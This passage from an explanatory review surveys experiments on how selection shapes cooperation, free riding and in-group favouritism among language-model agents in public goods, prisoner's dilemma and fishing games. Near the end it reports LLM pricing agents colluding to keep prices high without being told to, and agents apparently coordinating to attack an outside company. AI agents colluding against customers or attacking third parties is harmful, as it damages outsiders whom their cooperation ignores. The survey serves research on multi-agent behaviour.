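This steady contribution looks more like a habit than a decision to help. Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when contributing benefits nobody. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude's contribution fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, but at a risk of 10% both still contributed about 20. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but knowing this hardly affected how they played. A strong dislike of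 risk might also lead a player to contribute 20 at low risk, but it can't explain contributing at zero risk.

If every member of a group contributes exactly a fair share, the group misses its target as soon as one member contributes less. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok could still reach the target with a Qwen player because the other members contributed more than their fair share.

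To study selection, Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in groups with every other model, then simulated agents copying those that earned more. In a population of six, all the agents share one pool and face the same disaster, so whoever contributes least earns most, and Qwen did best. At a 90% risk of disaster, the models that remained after selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

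In a population of 30, each agent was grouped with a random sample of the others, and Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Suppose the risk is 90% and one Qwen player always makes its group miss the target. On average, it keeps 2.2 units and each of its Gemini companions keeps 2, so Qwen is ahead in a population of six. But in a population of 30, most Gemini players are in groups without Qwen and keep 20, so the average for all Gemini players is 16.9. Population size had the same effect in the fivefold game. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, Gemini overtook Qwen when the population reached only seven or eight.

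Gemini's success shows that selection can favour cooperation even when cooperators are far short of the 95% majority needed in the doubling game with groups of 64. But Gemini won with a fixed habit that happened to suit high risk. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations, even though contributing nothing would have been better for everyone. The winner could also change if selection was weak or if Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models, so the result doesn't show that fair-share models would win in general.

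### Pairs that can retaliate

The first experiments on selection among language models gave mixed results. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donor game, in which one player can give up something so that another gains more. After each generation, the more successful half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that part of the change came from how new agents wrote strategies and would have happened without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added their market without payments to check for this kind of effect.

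In 2025 Richard Willis and others began testing models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which played matches of 1,000 rounds against each other.

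In each simulated population of 12 agents, agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a randomly chosen agent until all 12 had the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive when the models received a plain request for a strategy. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The aggressive majority was 8 of the 12 agents.

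| | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models tested in 2025** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Models tested in 2026** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
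| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **If earnings made no difference** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case. With GPT-5.4 Mini, two cooperative strategies each earned 3 points a round when paired, while an aggressive strategy earned 1.08 against a cooperative one, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. An aggressive strategy gains once by exploiting a cooperator, but over 1,000 rounds it loses far more because the cooperator stops cooperating.

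Zúñiga Bolívar also tried two other kinds of prompt, one that disguised the game as a real situation and one that had the model criticise and improve its own strategy. With an equal start and no errors, cooperative agents were the most common winners in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents were in the other two. This is a clear bias against aggression, but the neutral strategies were often nearly as cooperative as the cooperative ones, so the count is weaker evidence of which of those two attitudes does better.

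The bias can disappear when moves are subject to error and most agents start out aggressive. Under those conditions, populations became entirely aggressive in 52–77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Errors hurt cooperative strategies because these strategies punish accidental defections as if they were deliberate, as in the matches between two tit-for-tat players. Self-criticism also helped the aggressive strategies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the aggressive share of outcomes from 2% to 23% when the strategies started in equal numbers, and from 12% to 59% when aggressive ones started in the majority.

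These figures come from one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Another set might behave differently, especially since each provider's model may have made mistakes when translating its strategies into code.

### Why the results differ

The prisoner's dilemma study and the simulations by Willis and colleagues in 2026 both used GPT-5.4 Mini. When agents played in pairs and both types started in equal numbers, aggressive GPT agents took over only 2% of populations. In public goods games with groups of 64, selfish GPT users grew to 65% of the population, even though users could choose five other combinations of model and attitude. A change in the model's general character can't explain the contrast, but the model did write new strategies for each game.

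Much of the difference seems to come from how much a free rider loses by free riding. In a pair, a partner can stop cooperating with a defector without harming anyone else. In Huynh and colleagues' game, one missing contribution can make the whole group miss its target, so when the risk of loss is high, a defector usually loses its own savings. In an anonymous group of 64 playing the doubling game, a free rider that withholds 1 unit loses only 0.03 units of return. The other members can't identify it, so they can't punish it without also punishing each other.

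A free rider's success also depends on whom it is compared with. Qwen won in a population of six, where all its rivals suffered from the same failed pool, but lost when the risk was high and enough of its rivals were in other groups. Willis and colleagues also let users copy people from other groups, but groups of 64 drawn at random from the same population are much alike, so no group does well enough to make free riders in other groups look unsuccessful.

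Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the copying method explains the conflict with the 2026 simulations. The two studies also differ in game length and in whether new attitudes can keep arising by chance. Running the prisoner's dilemma with the later copying rule, or the public goods game with groups of two, would help separate these explanations.

In these experiments, the third step of Hendrycks's argument holds only under some conditions. Selection favours selfish assistants in some games, but in others it eliminates them because selfishness gives them no advantage. Where selfish assistants won, they gained at the expense of other assistants and their users, whereas Hendrycks is mainly concerned with AI systems that gain at humanity's expense. The researchers controlled the copying in all the experiments, so none tests what would happen if AI systems could reproduce on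 their own.

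## Competition between whole groups of AI agents

In the simulations above, users compare individual assistants and copy whichever earns more. A company that runs a team of agents might instead look only at what the team produces, and keep or replace all its members together, as Muir did with his hens.

The two methods can select opposite behaviour. Suppose one team in the doubling game has four contributors, and another has three contributors and a free rider. The free rider ends with 2.5, more than any other agent, so copying the best agent means copying the free rider. But the first team earns 8 in total and the second earns 7, so copying the best team produces four contributors.

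### Copying the best team

In 2026 Luis Celiktemel and colleagues studied group selection in populations of LLM agents with evolving prompts. According to Huynh and colleagues, the prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. The collapse under individual selection agrees with simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which selfish assistants spread through large groups when individual users copied one another.

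Selecting teams probably works best when the teams are small. In the doubling game, one free rider lowers the team's total by 1, whatever the team's size, so a team of four drops from 8 to 7 and a team of 64 drops from 128 to 127. If luck changes each team's results by a few percent, an owner comparing large teams will hardly notice a single free rider.

In 2019, before language models could play such games, Jane Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to programs that learn from rewards. In one of their games, five players collected apples, which grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted river. The cleaner collected nothing in the meantime, while the others could keep collecting apples. Each player had one neural network that chose its actions and another that turned the rewards of all five players into an extra internal reward.

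Each action network's survival depended on its own player's success. But all five players in a game shared one motive network, whose survival depended on the group's total success. With this setup, players learned to cooperate even when the researchers grouped them at random. Random groups cooperated much less when each player had its own motive network, selected by that player's success. Sharing a motive network removes the free rider's advantage, because no player can get ahead of the rest of its group by having more selfish motives.

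Kumar and colleagues (2026) evolved written rules for whole societies of AI agents that had to survive in a simulated world. They gave each society a stability score from 0 to 1, based on productivity, survival and conflict. Societies given a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, those given rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.332, and those given the best evolved rules scored 0.556. Agents following the best evolved rules hardly talked to each other, which is surprising because talking reduced overuse of a shared resource in the experiments with people.

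The rules evolved on several "islands", separate pools of candidate rules that a computer improves in parallel to preserve variety, but the societies never interacted. The score also counted conflict against a society, so it favoured peaceful rules. A society with these rules might do badly against a neighbour that attacks it.

### Teams with a rival

Efferson and colleagues' model suggested that repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain cooperation better together than separately. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested for this effect by having six copies of a small language model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that their names would not suggest which to choose. The payoffs were the same as in Zúñiga Bolívar's study.

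There were three kinds of tournament, and each model played each kind five times:

- **No teams.** Everyone plays everyone else, and each agent's goal is the highest personal score.
- **Rivals only.** Two teams of three play each other, and the goal is the highest team score.
- **Rivals and teammates.** The agents have teams but play everyone, and the goal is the highest team and personal score.

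The table shows how often agents cooperated.

| | No teams | Rivals only | Rivals and teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All moves** | | | |
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| **First move with a new opponent** | | | |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third tournament, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito instead cooperated most when it met only rivals, and it treated teammates and rivals much alike. It also did worst on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it didn't understand the situation well enough to play for its team.

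But the extra cooperation may have little to do with rivalry. When two teammates play each other, their team gets 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with its teammates even if there is no other team. Agents in the second tournament never met a teammate, so they couldn't do this. A fourth tournament, with a team goal but no rival team, would show how much the rivalry adds.

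The first moves are also hard to interpret. Agents did not learn an opponent's identity or team until after the first round, and in the third tournament two of each agent's five opponents were teammates. An agent that cooperated in the first round might have been generous towards a stranger, or it might have cooperated in case the opponent was a teammate.

The second tournament doesn't isolate group competition either, because its matches could last several rounds. The teams also had the same model and instructions, so neither was set up to be more cooperative. Tonini and Galke don't report team scores, since agents could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. Their experiment shows how agents respond to having a team and a rival, but not whether cooperative teams beat selfish ones.

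### Villages on separate lakes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared groups with different attitudes. Ten villagers share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. The lake can replace at most 15 fish a round in the harsh version and 45 in the rich one. Villagers must eat a fixed amount each round and starve if their savings run out. They can punish each other and vote on a limit for everyone's catch. A group counts as surviving until the fish run out or the first villager starves.

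The first experiments used rule-based agents, which followed formulas and copied more successful villagers. Altruists started by fishing at 20–50% of full effort and selfish agents at 70–100%. Gupta and colleagues ran each combination of lake and population 100 times.

They then ran separate simulations with seven language models. They ran each combination ten times, for at most 50 rounds per run. Each agent started with a motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". The agents received no description of how their choices would affect their payoffs, so they had to learn this from results.

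| | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agents | Altruists last longest | Mixed populations last longest, and selfish ones outlast altruists |
| Larger language models | Altruists last longer | DeepSeek-R1 often reaches 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 last about 30 whatever their motto |
| Smaller language models | Populations collapse early whatever their motto | Selfish populations often last longer |

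Altruists lose their lead on the rich lake because they may take too little to survive. A villager who needs 4 fish a round but catches only 3 will eventually starve, even if the lake is full. Gupta and colleagues think mixed populations of rule-based agents do well there because villagers have more varied habits to copy. The language models didn't copy each other's strategies directly, which may be why their mixed populations had no consistent advantage.

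The choice of model mattered more than the share of altruists. On the rich lake, differences between models accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists accounted for 2%. On the harsh lake, the share of altruists had no reliable effect across all models combined, because it helped the larger models but not the smaller ones.

It is also unclear how much of the rule-based altruists' success comes from restraint alone. Gupta and colleagues write that altruists punish more than selfish agents do, but in their list of parameters, altruists have at most a 10% chance of punishing a violation, while selfish agents have a 40–50% chance. Under the same parameters, agents lose nothing by punishing, which removes the usual reason to leave punishment to others.

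Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without the vote, without the information about other villagers' success, and without either, to find out what helped the language models' populations survive. The first figure in the table is calculated from the averages they report.

| What villagers could do | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote and learn from successful villagers | 23.0 |
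| Only vote | 27.1 |
| Only learn from successful villagers | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Agreeing on a rule helped much more than learning from whoever was doing well. Populations that started out selfish did especially well with only a vote, lasting 38 rounds on average. In such a population, learning from the villager who is most successful in the short run may mean copying the one emptying the lake fastest. A vote alone was not enough for every model. GPT-4o's populations lasted 17 rounds with only a vote, while those of the other two models lasted 32.

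Each population had its own lake, so these experiments compare how long groups last without letting them compete. A selfish village that ran out of fish could not send its boats to the altruists' lake, but restraint is most likely to fail when selfish groups can do that.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues simulate a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society of LLM agents with different moral dispositions. The agents have to perceive their surroundings, remember events and reason about what to do, so researchers can study how memory or judgement affects the success of moral agents. Simpler models leave out these effects. But an altruist that thrives in a mixed society may do so because of the companions it happens to have. To compare societies, researchers would also need to run some made up mostly of altruists and others mostly of selfish agents.

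### How closed do groups have to be?

If agents or their users can copy outsiders, a habit that benefits individuals can spread into a successful group and harm it. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, studied this problem in a model of people who use AI. Some use it as a "complement", asking for advice but doing the work themselves, while others use it as a "substitute" and let it do most of the work.

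In the model, everyone learns a skill from the best person in the group. Most learners fall short of their teacher, but a few do better and become the next teachers. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces learners' errors but makes their results more alike. In one setting, complements cut the typical error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while substitutes cut both by half. The table applies these cuts to groups of 1,000, starting from a typical error of 5 points and a spread of 1 without AI.

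| Everyone in the group uses | Average learner, compared with the teacher | Best learner, compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 points worse | 2.5 points better |
| AI as a complement | 3.5 points worse | 3.1 points better |
| AI as a substitute | 2.2 points worse | 1.2 points better |

In a mixed group, everybody learns from the same teacher, so people who use substitutes are about 1.2 points ahead of those who use complements. Others copy them, and substitutes spread. But a group that uses complements improves by 3.1 points per generation, compared with 1.2 for a group that uses substitutes, because its results vary more and its best learner is further above the average.

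In one simulation of 1,000 people in three groups, complements became dominant when 85% of encounters were reserved for members of the same group. Without groups, substitutes took over. With other settings, complements spread only if more than about 90% of encounters were reserved in this way. These thresholds depend on assumptions about how AI affects learning, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that those assumptions still need testing.

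The model is about people, but owners of agent teams could face the same problem. If companies keep their teams' prompts secret, a selfish prompt that does well in one team will spread slowly to others. If all companies take the prompts with the highest individual scores from the same public library, their teams will soon resemble each other, and selection between teams will have little effect.

### Favouring one's own group

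Agents that cooperate within a group may treat outsiders worse. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested this with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents received arbitrary group names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Separate decisions then showed how each agent's treatment of the two groups depended on their names and on what the agent had seen.

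Many models strongly favoured their own group because of its name alone, as long as they gave up no points by doing so. When they could keep points for themselves, the name mattered much less and their experience of the group mattered more. The table shows results for some of the models when they could keep points. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to its own group minus the number it gives to the other.

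| | Favouritism due to the name | Added by ten rounds of experience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Most models also extended this favouritism to strangers with the same group name. To find the cause, Chen replaced the agents' real experience with invented histories. Favouritism was close to zero when the histories showed members treating both groups equally, and the agents favoured the other group when the histories showed members doing so. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models, so the agents seem to have been following their group's example.

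Groups of such agents can therefore cooperate internally without harming outsiders, if they treat outsiders fairly from the start. But a slight initial bias could grow, because agents that see favouritism will show more of it. The newest models mostly avoided this by splitting points evenly. GPT-6 Astra still responded strongly to an invented history of favouritism, however, so it may stop treating outsiders fairly in a group that already discriminates.

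When agents had to choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy and an outsider who had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the member.

Chen also let agents move to a richer group. They didn't move on their own initiative, even when moving was free, though many agents using weaker models accepted an invitation. If this holds more widely, successful groups of agents will attract few members unless they recruit. That would slow the spread of their habits but also protect them from free riders drawn by their prosperity.

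### When cooperation harms outsiders

Sometimes a group's whole gain comes at the expense of outsiders. Suppose two bakeries use AI agents to set their prices. A loaf costs €1 to make, and 100 customers will each pay up to €3 for one. If competition brings the price down to €1.20, each bakery sells 50 loaves and makes a profit of €10. If both agents keep the price at €3, each bakery still sells 50 loaves but makes €100, and the customers pay €180 more in total.

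The bakeries face a social dilemma. Either one could charge €2.90, sell all 100 loaves and earn €190, but a price war would leave both worse off. Their agents show restraint by not undercutting each other, and the same threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game can sustain the high price. If undercutting ends the arrangement for good, the bakery that undercuts gains €90 once and loses €90 in every later round, so the arrangement can last if the chance of another round is at least one half.

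In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Reputation and enforceable contracts could make such collusion more stable. A developer who trains agents to cooperate in every social dilemma would therefore also train them to overcharge customers. Agents need to consider who their cooperation harms, but most of these games don't count customers' payoffs.

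Agents can also harm outsiders more directly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had worked together in July to attack an outside company, Hugging Face.

Selection between teams might not remove collusion or attacks on others. If an owner keeps the team that earns most, a team that does these things can win as easily as one that works well, unless the owner or a court makes the team pay for the damage. Two disciplined teams could also waste resources fighting each other, as human groups did in contests for a fixed prize.

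### Rivals that can go bankrupt

No published study seems to have let rival organisations of AI agents compete for real customers, money or computing power, with the losers closing down. In such an experiment, one organisation might share its earnings among its agents and limit what each can spend, while another rewards each agent for its own results. Both would start with the same budget and models, and either could use its profits to open new branches.

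Researchers could then vary whether organisations can hire each other's agents, copy each other's rules or draw on the same resource. They would also have to record what happens to customers and other outsiders, because an organisation's profits don't show whether it created wealth or took it from someone else.

The experiment would also need many organisations, because when only two compete, one can win by damaging the other even if it also harms itself.
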